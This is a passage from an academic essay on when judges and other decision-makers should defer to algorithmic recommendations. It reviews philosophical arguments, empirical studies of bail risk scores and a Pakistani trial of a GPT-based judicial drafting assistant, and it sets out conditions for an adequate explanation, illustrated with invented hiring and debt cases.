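Following the tool in this example is not arbitrary, because the judge knows how often each of them is right. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a known record reduces the problem, but add that the human and the tool may have equally good records and that a record can be hard to establish. On a yes-or-no question, two parties with equal accuracy are each right in exactly half of their disagreements, so their records don't show which one to follow. Herbert's record is hard to measure because the company never employed the people he turned away. Similarly, a bail court learns whether a released defendant came back, but not whether a detained one would have.

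Some philosophers would give a track record far more weight. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes preemptionism, which applies Raz's account of an arbitrator's ruling to beliefs. On this view, if a source is reliably better than you, its verdict should replace your own reasons, because mixing them back in risks making you less accurate. The judge who is right 80% of the time, for example, loses accuracy on average if she overrides the tool without special information.

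Lange rejects preemptionism for AI. He would have people defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last exception matters most in court. A judge who learns that the defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital can apply it only if the tool did not already account for that fact, so she needs to know which facts the tool used. Even a sensible policy of deference therefore requires some explanation, at least a list of those facts.

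A good record can thus make deference reasonable. Baum and colleagues' word "arbitrary" obscures this. A judge who relies on the record is still deferring, however, because it gives her a reason to follow the tool in general but no way to tell whether it is right on the point in dispute.

### London's case for accuracy over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London accepts this result for medicine and sees little wrong with it. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his case before answering it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that whether a treatment works matters more to patients than whether their doctor knows why. If an unexplained model diagnoses disease more accurately than a simpler one that doctors can follow, choosing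 the simpler one puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it is shown to have some benefit that makes up for this risk.

Plausible explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Even when an explanation satisfies the decision-maker, the recommendations still need to be checked.

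Hatherley and colleagues reply that accurate output alone does not make anyone healthier. Doctors have to use the tool and interpret its results well, so a less accurate tool that they understand may do more good. This is a fair objection to always preferring accuracy, but it describes a possibility that someone would have to test for each tool. They also doubt that explanations added afterwards settle disagreements. Highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced a result gives a doctor little reason to accept that result, particularly if she disagrees. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, by contrast, that even approximate explanations can make doctors and tools more accurate together.

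The best reply for legal decisions is that London's argument depends on proven accuracy. Proving accuracy requires a test that does not depend on the disputed judgment. A court can run such a test on narrow questions, such as whether a tool found the date of last payment in a file. It cannot do so when two parents disagree about whether their children should change schools, because it has little to compare the ruling with except other people's opinions. The parents are also entitled to have a judge weigh their arguments, whereas a patient mainly wants to get better. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public were less likely to favor interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

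London's argument therefore holds for narrow tasks on which a tool has passed a realistic test, but not for contested issues that have no such test. Even in medicine, whether a tool needs an explanation depends on what it does. After reviewing the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every tool that lacks an explanation.

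### Following whoever is more confident

A tool could attach a probability to each recommendation, and the judge could follow the tool whenever its confidence exceeded hers. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that this rule is not safe in general, although the probability seems to supply the missing information about the case.

They assume that both parties are calibrated, which means that when one of them is 80% sure, the answer is right 80% of the time. This assumption favors the objection, since people are often overconfident. They call a rule for combining the two probabilities reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party would alone. They prove that every reliable rule amounts to always following the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the two probabilities is therefore not reliable,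 and neither is following the more confident party.

A second invented example shows how this can happen. A judge and a tool each answer the same 140 yes-or-no questions.

| Cases | Judge | Tool | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes, 80% sure | Yes, 80% sure | Yes in all 80 |
| 20 | Yes, 80% sure | No, 75% sure | No in all 20 |
| 20 | No, 75% sure | Yes, 80% sure | No in all 20 |
| 20 | No, 75% sure | No, 75% sure | No in 10, yes in 10 |

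The judge and the tool are both calibrated. The judge is 80% sure when she answers yes, and is right in 80 of 100 such cases. She is 75% sure when she answers no, and is right in 30 of 40. The tool's figures are the same, so each gets 110 answers right. But in all 40 cases where they disagree, the more confident answer is wrong, so a judge who chose it each time would get only 90 right. Her 80% confidence is accurate across all the cases where she answers yes, but not across those where the tool disagrees.

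Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that can make collaboration work. One is independent errors, which nobody can guarantee when a judge and a tool rely on the same file. The other is data on how the human and the tool perform together, including which tends to be right when they disagree. A court could collect such data for questions with checkable answers, and confidence scores would then help. A judge can also safely reject the tool's answer, however high its confidence score, when she is certain it is wrong, for example because a stamped filing proves that the creditor sued in time.

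Where such data exist, confidence scores can free the judge from choosing one policy for every case, but they do not let her examine the disagreement. If the score drops from 90% to 70%, the tool becomes easier to override, but she cannot learn from the score whether the hospital stay should have counted.

### Looking at the case again

Herbert has more than two options in practice. He can reopen April's file, call her referees or ask a colleague. Under the formula above, any further work that lifts the judge above 59% in disagreements will make her more accurate, whether or not it draws on the tool's reasons.

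*Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic tool should consult another doctor. Suppose the first judge, on disagreeing with the tool, likewise consults a colleague who is also right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the judge's and the tool's. The colleague would pick the right side in 80% of disagreements, and accuracy would again reach 91% without any explanation from the tool.

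This objection refutes any claim that the tool itself must always supply the reasons. A judge who gathers more evidence and thinks the matter through is neither blindly rejecting the recommendation nor deferring to it, but she needs time to do this. The court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per file, and Nevada hoped to cut the time for a referee's ruling to five minutes. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that a second opinion may delay urgent treatment, and that the second doctor may recommend something different again.

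A fresh review can also miss the basis for the recommendation. Rereading April's application would not show Herbert a pattern that appears only in the careers of thousands of other people. If the tool reported that pattern, he would know what to investigate.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A judge can use even a bare recommendation to decide which files to reopen, if she works out her own answer first and then looks for disagreements. In the first numerical example, the 71 agreements contain only 3 errors, while in each of the 29 disagreements either she or the tool is wrong, so her spare time is better spent on the 29. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes research that similarly concluded that people are most likely to improve their accuracy on the points where they and an algorithm disagree.

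When a recommendation matches the first judge's view, her chance of being right rises from 80% to 96%, so she can sign those rulings with more confidence and move on. Baum and colleagues therefore go too far when they call a recommendation pointless if it matches the human's view.

That confidence depends on the judge and the tool making errors independently. Suppose the tool learned from past rulings that share the judge's blind spots, so that whenever it is wrong, she is wrong too. They would then agree in 95 cases out of 100 and be wrong together in 15 of them. When they agreed, they would be right 84% of the time, barely better than her own 80%. In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue that agreement needs reasons as much as disagreement does, because two parties can reach the same answer by coincidence. They add that if doctors had to seek a second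 opinion after every agreement as well, the tool would slow them down instead of saving time.

Disagreement can serve as an alarm only if the judge answers before she sees the recommendation. Kempt and Nagel foresee doctors looking at the machine's diagnosis first and then working backwards to a matching one of their own, so that they never record a disagreement. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, would avoid this problem by having tools give no recommendation, only evidence for and against the options people are considering.

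The alarm shows the judge where to look, but not what she should find there. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) similarly argues that people should respond to the reasons for a conflict with an algorithm, not to the mere fact that a conflict exists.

### Moving partway towards the tool

When the question is one of amount, the judge can adjust her answer instead of choosing between hers and the tool's. Suppose she would award €6,000 in damages and the tool recommends €10,000, so she awards €8,000. The midpoint's error is never larger than the average error of the two estimates. If the right award is €9,000, her original figure is off by €3,000, while the tool's figure and the midpoint are each off by €1,000. The tool has improved her award without her knowing its reasons, a case that Baum and colleagues' dilemma does not cover.

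Compromise works less well when the gap has a single cause. Suppose the whole €4,000 is a repair bill that the tool included and the judge left out because she thought the contract excluded it. The contract either covers the repair or it does not, so a compromise of €8,000 must be wrong. She could not defend that figure to either party, and she would not know there was a question about the contract unless the tool showed her the bill.

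Pozzi and colleagues give a medical example in which moving partway toward a tool's recommendation is sensible. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The tool recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor prefers close monitoring. After seeing the recommendation, she might settle on a short course of treatment. This is a good counterexample to the claim that she must either obey the tool or overrule it. But she can supply the reasons for the compromise herself, because she knows what each treatment does and why a short course carries less risk of bleeding.

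A bail judge can also impose conditions that fall between detention and unconditional release, but to choose one she needs to know which risk she is addressing. Text-message reminders may help a man who forgets his hearings, but they will do nothing about a risk of violence. If the system gives her only the label "high risk", she cannot tell which condition to choose.

### Trust in experts who give no reasons

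People follow doctors, lawyers and auditors without understanding their reasons. Human thinking is opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and others, who observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and "invent post hoc rationalizations". It may therefore seem unfair to demand reasons from software when a judge relies on a pathologist whose training she does not share.

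One reply is that a person can usually question a human expert. Lange notes that experts work within shared standards, so others can often reconstruct their reasoning and notice when it is incoherent. Many AI systems, by Lange's account, show neither hesitation nor reasoning that users can examine. Jongsma and Sand add that professionals test one another's expertise by exchanging reasons. They think the label "expert" may be enough for a member of the public, but not for a colleague facing a difficult case. Language models narrow this gap because they can answer follow-up questions, though their answers may not reflect what produced the recommendation.

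*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. That result will not hold for every tool, since the judge in the first numerical example does better by following her tool than by relying on her own judgment.

The stronger reply is that a judge decides for other people and owes them her own judgment on the issues, whereas a patient who follows her doctor's advice is deciding about her own body and may trust whomever she likes. The judge may still take a blood-alcohol reading or an interpreter's translation on trust if the parties can challenge it, because neither is a recommendation on how to rule. When an expert witness testifies on a disputed issue, the other side can usually cross-examine him about his reasons.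 Ordinary trust in experts thus supports deference on inputs like readings and translations and in a person's own affairs, but not on the issues the judge has a duty to decide.

### Why deference is silent

Suppose Herbert defers and takes April off the list. He has to give a reason on the company's form, and he writes that the other three candidates have managed larger teams. This is true and a respectable ground for preferring them, but it played no part in his decision, because he already knew it when he ranked April among the top three. April, her lawyer and Herbert's manager would all read the form and see an ordinary hiring decision.

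Many contested cases have reasonable arguments on both sides, so a decision-maker who follows the tool can usually find support for the result in the case file. Readers of her written justification will assume that the reasons it gives are the ones that persuaded her, and often nothing in the text would show otherwise. She may believe this herself, since people can be mistaken about their own motives.

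A single file therefore rarely shows that a decision-maker deferred to a system. The Quebec arbitrator's award did because its citations were fictitious, and real citations to the same effect would have given the parties much less evidence of it. A pattern across many files can show more. Barot describes the case of SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. Bank employees formally decided whether to lend, but by her account they never contested the score, and the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as an automated decision.

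People would rarely need to override an excellent tool, so a low override rate does not prove deference on its own. It is stronger evidence when compared with a record of what people thought before they saw the recommendation. The judge in the first numerical example would disagree with the tool in 29 cases out of 100 if she answered first. If she disagrees in only 2 when she sees its answer first, she has probably adopted its view in most of the other 27. Some of those may be well-founded changes of mind, but her written reasons would look much the same if she had simply deferred.

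Rejection can also go unnoticed, because a judge who ignores every score still writes ordinary rulings. Barot finds both blind acceptance and rejection on principle in the research. How often judges do either is an empirical question. Some workplaces make deference easier to hide than rejection. Nevada's plan, for example, would have investigated referees only when they disagreed with the software.

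Adding an explanation does not necessarily lead the decision-maker to give reasons of his own. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explainable systems can create a false impression of meaningful human control and lead people to assign responsibility wrongly. If the hiring tool gives Herbert three fluent reasons for excluding April, he can paste them into the form without thinking of his own. The tool's reasons help him decide only if he weighs them against the ones he already had. He could then write that he had ranked April in the top three for her experience but changed his mind because the tool predicted she would leave early. April would at least know what to answer, and she might point out that she stayed nine years in her last job.

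## How judges respond to recommendations in practice

Researchers have compared judges' decisions with software's recommendations in tens of thousands of real cases. Judges seldom followed a tool completely or ignored it altogether. On average, their decisions shifted slightly towards its recommendations, and in one large study most judges were poor at telling which recommendations to reject. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tools that produce risk scores. Far fewer studies cover judges who use software that generates text, and those studies measure different things.

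### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The first field experiment on the PSA began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which frees the defendant on a signed promise to return, and cash bail. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, one for each defendant.

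The printout gave the judges the three scores, an overall recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. Because the weights are public, a judge could have reworked the scores by hand, as in the earlier shoplifting example. The printout contained no argument that these facts called for cash bail in this case. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, none of which affects the scores.

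Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that judges' decisions matched the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. The 75.5% figure alone therefore overstates how much judges deferred to the recommendation. Showing it raised agreement by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that seems to be the figure for judges who did not receive it.

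*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in a second trial, which had a similar design but far more cases and took place in four Utah counties. Utah judges decided on paper, without a hearing or lawyers. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal records they chose to look up. The PSA report listed the values of all nine factors and the events that produced them. The table shows how often judges followed the tool's recommendations, calculated from both trials' results. "Release" means release on a promise to return, without cash bail.

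| Tool's recommendation | Dane County, not shown | Dane County, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Anything stricter | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| All cases | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Judges in Dane County were more lenient than the tool, while judges in Utah were much harsher. In both places, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points, but most disagreements remained. Utah's judges decided without a hearing, so they had little information that the tool lacked, yet they still refused release to more than 70% of the people the tool recommended releasing. Many of them were probably willing to accept less risk than the recommendations allowed, and a fuller explanation of the score would not have changed that.

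To test whether the PSA improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A judge could give a signature bond to someone who went on to offend or miss court, or demand cash from someone who would have done neither. The second error can't be observed directly, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would neither offend nor miss court. If judges in one group gave signature bonds to fewer of these people, they must have demanded cash from more of them.

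Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between cases in which judges had the PSA printout and cases in which they did not. Judges gave 705 signature bonds in each group, and 211 of those defendants had new criminal activity on record in the group without the printout, compared with 202 in the group with it. The totals could be similar even if the printout prevented some errors and caused others. Following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judges made, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The judges were therefore right, on the whole, to resist its harsher recommendations.

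In the Utah analysis, Imai and colleagues show that how good decisions made with the PSA look depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail against the harm of a new crime. The more weight the harm of cash bail gets, the better those decisions look. They also point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, whereas a judge needs to know whether cash bail would change that behavior. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and others would offend either way. The judge cannot tell from a list of the factors behind the score which kind of defendant she is dealing with.

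### Who gains from overriding

Overriding a recommendation is useful only if the judge does so in the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had its own risk tool, and judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation and the risk factors. The report also included facts the tool did not use, such as a description of the charges, where the defendant lived, and any warning from a pretrial officer.

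Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They still paid attention to the tool, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

A lenient judge will release more people who misbehave than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. To estimate how detained people would have behaved, they used the records of more lenient judges, who received similar cases more or less at random. On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges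 would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

This comes close to the arbitrary choice that Baum and colleagues predicted for Herbert, the manager who disagreed with a hiring tool. Herbert had no explanation, but these judges could see the factors and had been trained in how the scores worked. Knowing what went into a recommendation was evidently not enough to help most of them reject it in the right cases.

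The other 10% of judges outperformed the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, for defendants with similar scores, and used the recorded factors in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the tool did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors in the report, such as a threat to a victim, which predict more. They also relied more on money bail, while the stronger judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling for mental illness.

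The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey about money bail, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay. The two groups did not differ in experience or politics, but the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

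These comparisons are only suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample and Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably. They also assume that judges should care only about missed hearings and new arrests, as the law there requires at the bail stage. Still, the pattern fits Lange's exception for reasons a system did not consider, since the best judges added relevant facts to the tool's assessment.

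The results also conflict with those from Dane County, where judges did better than the PSA. The tools and the hearings both differ. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and rarely involved a prosecutor, so they may have had less to add.

### Virginia's fading score and Kentucky's new rule

At sentencing, judges have better grounds to depart from a risk score because they may also consider what punishment the offender deserves. Virginia introduced a sentencing risk score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways, so the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.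 In a working-paper version, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

According to the abstract of that version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, judges systematically treated young defendants leniently despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old has a good reason for leniency, and the score leaves that judgment to her. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges also departed from the tool's advice towards longer sentences for Black defendants, which is harder to defend because it may reflect bias.

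Judges cannot easily compensate for a defendant's age if they do not know how much it contributed to the risk score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports a warning from Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that a "high risk" label may lower a judge's opinion of a defendant's character even when the label is mainly due to his age. Judges "might unknowingly and unintentionally use youth as a blame-aggravator". In a survey the article cites, only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with their risk tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. The leniency that Stevenson and Doleac found suggests that many judges avoided this mistake, but they could have corrected for age more accurately if they had known how many points it added.

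Kentucky's judges responded much more strongly to a recommendation that gave them almost no new information. Before June 2011, court officers could tell a judge over the phone that a defendant was low, moderate or high risk, without giving the points behind the label. A new law then made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases just below the high-risk line.

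Some judges may have ignored the risk labels before the law made officers mention them, so part of the change could have come from the labels themselves. Albright adjusted for this and also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious to any judge. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in that group.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the law recommended release. The study did not measure judges' motives, but this account fits the results better than the idea that the recommendation improved their predictions. A better explanation from the tool would not prevent this kind of deference, since a judge who follows the tool to protect herself has little use for its reasons.

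### A drafting assistant for Pakistan's judges

The largest study of judges and generative AI comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

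- 1,197 received the assistant and six lectures on using it, including how to check its citations;
- 180 received the assistant and a general course on law and technology;
- 182 took the general course without the assistant.

The specific training led judges to log in about 56 more times and send about 212 more prompts than the third group, against 10 logins and 25 prompts for those with the general course. It also led them to make more requests to improve or summarise a text and ask fewer open legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer and the judge has more work to do to check it. Changes to a judge's own paragraph are easier to check because she can compare the result with what she wrote.

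Courts resolved more cases where more judges had the assistant and the specific training. In a district with the median share of such judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and it held up across several checks. For a typical increase in exposure, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of the average, and this result was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. Pakistan publishes these figures by district, so the estimates compare districts. They use a single year of results and count only the judges who began the specific training in March 2024.

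Appeal rates do not show whether judges caught the assistant's wrong answers. A losing party appeals if she suspects a mistake, can afford to continue, and thinks she might win. If JudgeGPT gives the wrong limitation period and the judge copies it into a ruling, the losing party may never learn of the error. Better prose could reduce appeals by making bad rulings more convincing. Reversals by higher courts would be somewhat better evidence, but they take years to appear, and Mehmood and colleagues could not yet measure them.

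They also compared each judge's rulings from before and after the training. A language model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and the specific training, and in 42% for judges without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. This is reasonable evidence that the writing did not get worse, but weak evidence of whether the right party won, because the model assessed the text of the ruling, and a clear, well-organised ruling can still omit the argument that should have decided the case.

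The chat logs provide more direct evidence about decision authority. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help putting it into words, as Judge Rodriguez does in Texas. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an order without much guidance. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but a fifth is a large share to be asking for substantive help. The logs do not show what judges did with the responses, and a judge may have asked for a ruling, disliked it and written her own.

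### The dispute over automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research on risk scores that judges do not over-rely on them or treat them as shortcuts. They point to frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the declining use of scores in Virginia. They think this evidence should calm fears among lawyers about automation bias, and cite Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich's work on public administration as an example of those fears. They acknowledge that the good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

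Their evidence refutes the prediction that judges will simply follow a score, but it is weaker evidence about over-reliance. A judge who overrides 18% of recommendations may be overriding correct ones and accepting incorrect ones, and most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have chosen badly which to override. The Kentucky evidence also shows that a recommendation can change judges' decisions substantially when it shields them from blame. Research on automation bias in other occupations gives legal scholars a reason to expect it in court, but bail judges have not behaved as that research might suggest.

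The two sides may disagree partly because they have different kinds of tools in mind. A score of 5 estimates risk and leaves the judge to decide what to do about it. She can depart from it in a moment, and it does not help her write her reasons. A draft ruling already contains the result and the reasons, and rejecting it may mean hours of work. It also resembles the drafts that judges are used to getting from clerks they trust. Findings about how judges respond to scores may therefore be a poor guide to how they respond to drafts.

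Workload may also contribute to deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that research on automation bias finds it matters, as do differences in how individuals think. But haste alone does not produce deference. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city held hearings of under five minutes, and Utah's judges decided from a few pages, yet both groups often rejected the tool's advice. An experienced bail judge can form her own view of a shoplifting arrest in a minute, but a Nevada referee cannot do that with a long hearing transcript, nor can a Los Angeles court attorney with a 55-page file. Time pressure is probably most dangerous when reading the recommendation takes much less time than forming an independent view.

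The effort and risk of disagreeing also affect how judges respond. Kentucky asked judges who disagreed for only a few words, yet decisions still shifted a lot, perhaps because following the recommendation protected judges. Nevada's department planned to investigate only disagreements. If such a department also supplied a finished draft, its referees would have less work and less to fear if they signed it.

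This account of the dispute is still mostly inference, because no study described here gave judges the same advice sometimes as a score and sometimes as a draft. A good test would also include some advice known to be wrong, vary the time available, and compare the results with those of judges without the tool. Worledge and colleagues made part of that comparison for the Default Assistant, but their reviewers were law students. The Pakistani trial studied judges using a drafting tool but did not record which answers were wrong.

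## What an explanation must contain to be adequate

An explanation is adequate if the decision-maker can use it to judge the recommendation on its merits and give her own reasons for following or rejecting it. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study could see every factor behind a recommendation but still chose badly which recommendations to reject. Their explanations were accurate but did not help them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

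Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also define a good explanation by its purpose, which they measure as the improvement in the user's decisions. They prove that an explanation computed from a tool's input and output gives no new information to an ideal user who already has the input, because she would draw every correct inference from it unaided. A judge with a few minutes to read a 55-page file cannot do that. An explanation helps her by saving her reading and reasoning, so its adequacy depends on her question and the time she has. Measuring improvement as Guo and colleagues do requires a known right answer, which courts often lack, so the definition here also requires that the judge be able to give her own reasons.

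### A debt claim with two dates

In this invented case, a credit-card company sues a man for an unpaid balance. He does not respond, and the company asks for a default judgment. By law, a creditor has to sue within four years of the last payment, and the court itself has to check that the creditor met this deadline. The company filed its claim on 10 March 2025.

Page 3 of the complaint gives the date of the last payment as 2 May 2021. If that date is right, the company had until 2 May 2025 to sue and did so with 53 days to spare. The account history attached as an exhibit on page 41 gives the date as 14 January 2021. If that date is right, the time limit expired on 14 January 2025 and the claim is 55 days late. The court's decision-support tool recommends "Satisfied". The defendant is not there to point out the exhibit, so the judge has to notice the conflict and decide which document to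 believe.

### Six conditions

An adequate explanation:

1. addresses the legal test;
2. is faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact produced the output;
3. is verifiable, meaning that the user can check its claims against the sources in the time available;
4. states what the tool did not consider and how uncertain the output is;
5. has separate steps, so that the user can reject one without the rest;
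6. gives reasons that someone can answer with a counter-argument.

The judge has to rule on whether this company sued within four years of the last payment, so she needs an explanation based on the facts of this case. Learning that similar companies usually sue on time does not help her. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, applies the same standard to a language model's legal reasoning, which must interpret the facts of the case and apply the article in dispute to them. The study ranks such reasoning above correctly predicting the court's ruling, partly because a prediction can be wrong just because the case was ambiguous.

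Faithfulness matters because the judge may otherwise examine the wrong thing. If the tool relied on the creditor's name but its explanation discusses dates, she will check the dates and never question the use of the name. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that gives coherent psychological reasons for a person's choice has shown that it can write a rationale, but not that it has identified what drove the choice. Herbert, the hiring manager, likewise could not trace his disagreement with the tool to its source if the tool's stated reasons had played no part in its recommendation.

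*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for the third condition, claiming that an explanation helps a person decide only as far as it lets her verify the answer. Suppose software reports that a maze has a way through. Given only that answer, she has to solve the maze herself or trust the software, but if the software highlights a path, she can check the answer by following it. In the debt case, a page number next to the payment date likewise lets her check the date. A highlighted path can confirm that the maze has a solution but can't rule one out, because a path that runs into a wall shows only that this path fails.

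For the fourth condition, Barot (2024) proposes in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* that developers tell users a system's known limits, the tasks it does less well, and its margins of error in testing. The judge also needs to know what the tool left out of this particular file. As Baum and colleagues explain in a footnote, a recommendation may be the best one possible on the tool's information, while the human knows something else, and only the two together show that following it would be a terrible decision. For example, the judge may know that this company's complaints often give the date it wrote off the debt instead of the date of the last payment. She can use that knowledge if she learns that the tool took its date from the complaint.

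She may also agree with the tool about the four-year limit and the filing date but not about the payment. If it gives her only one score, she has to accept or reject all three together. Williams lists a similar option for lawyers who would find a whole task too much work to verify. They can break it up and use the tool only for the parts where they know how reliable it is and can check its results.

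The last condition, from Kolářová and Schmude's *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2026), is that explanations should present several points of view and invite opposition, more like a debate than a manual. One of their examples, about an Austrian system that rates jobseekers' chances of employment, gives arguments on both sides of whether misclassification could harm people. They are writing about affected persons, but a judge in a default case needs the opposing argument at least as much, because the person who would normally make it has not appeared.

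### Feature weights and counterfactuals

A feature weight is a number that shows how far one part of the input pushed the output towards a particular answer. In a weighted sum such as the Public Safety Assessment, the weights are simply the points. For more complex models, programs estimate them afterwards. One such program, LIME, changes the input slightly many times, records how the output moves, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the debt claim, the judge might see this:

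- Satisfied, 91% confidence
- Date in complaint: +0.38
- Sworn statement attached: +0.21
- Creditor is a national bank: +0.14
- Date in exhibit: −0.09

The last line is a useful hint that something in the exhibit counts against the claim. But legal rules do not work by adding up such numbers. If the exhibit is right, the claim is late, however many sworn statements the company attached. The list does not give the exhibit's date, and she cannot confirm from the file that the complaint deserves 0.38.

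When the input is text, software often highlights the influential passages instead of listing weights. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two ways of choosing the passages, using a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They measured faithfulness by deleting text and watching the model's confidence, *p*:

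sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p* with the full text − *p* with only the highlights)

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p* with the full text − *p* without the highlights)

Suppose the debt tool is 91% confident with the full file, 88% with only the highlighted passages, and 40% without them. Sufficiency is 0.97 and comprehensiveness is 0.51, so the highlights cover most of what the model relied on. Namazov and colleagues then adjust both figures for what the model would predict from an empty input.

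The highlights scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the grounds lawyers gave. One legal expert marked the facts that supported a violation in ten cases, and a second expert assessed those facts alongside the software's highlights. Ten cases is a small sample, but it is enough to show that an explanation can accurately identify what influenced a model's output without addressing the legal test.

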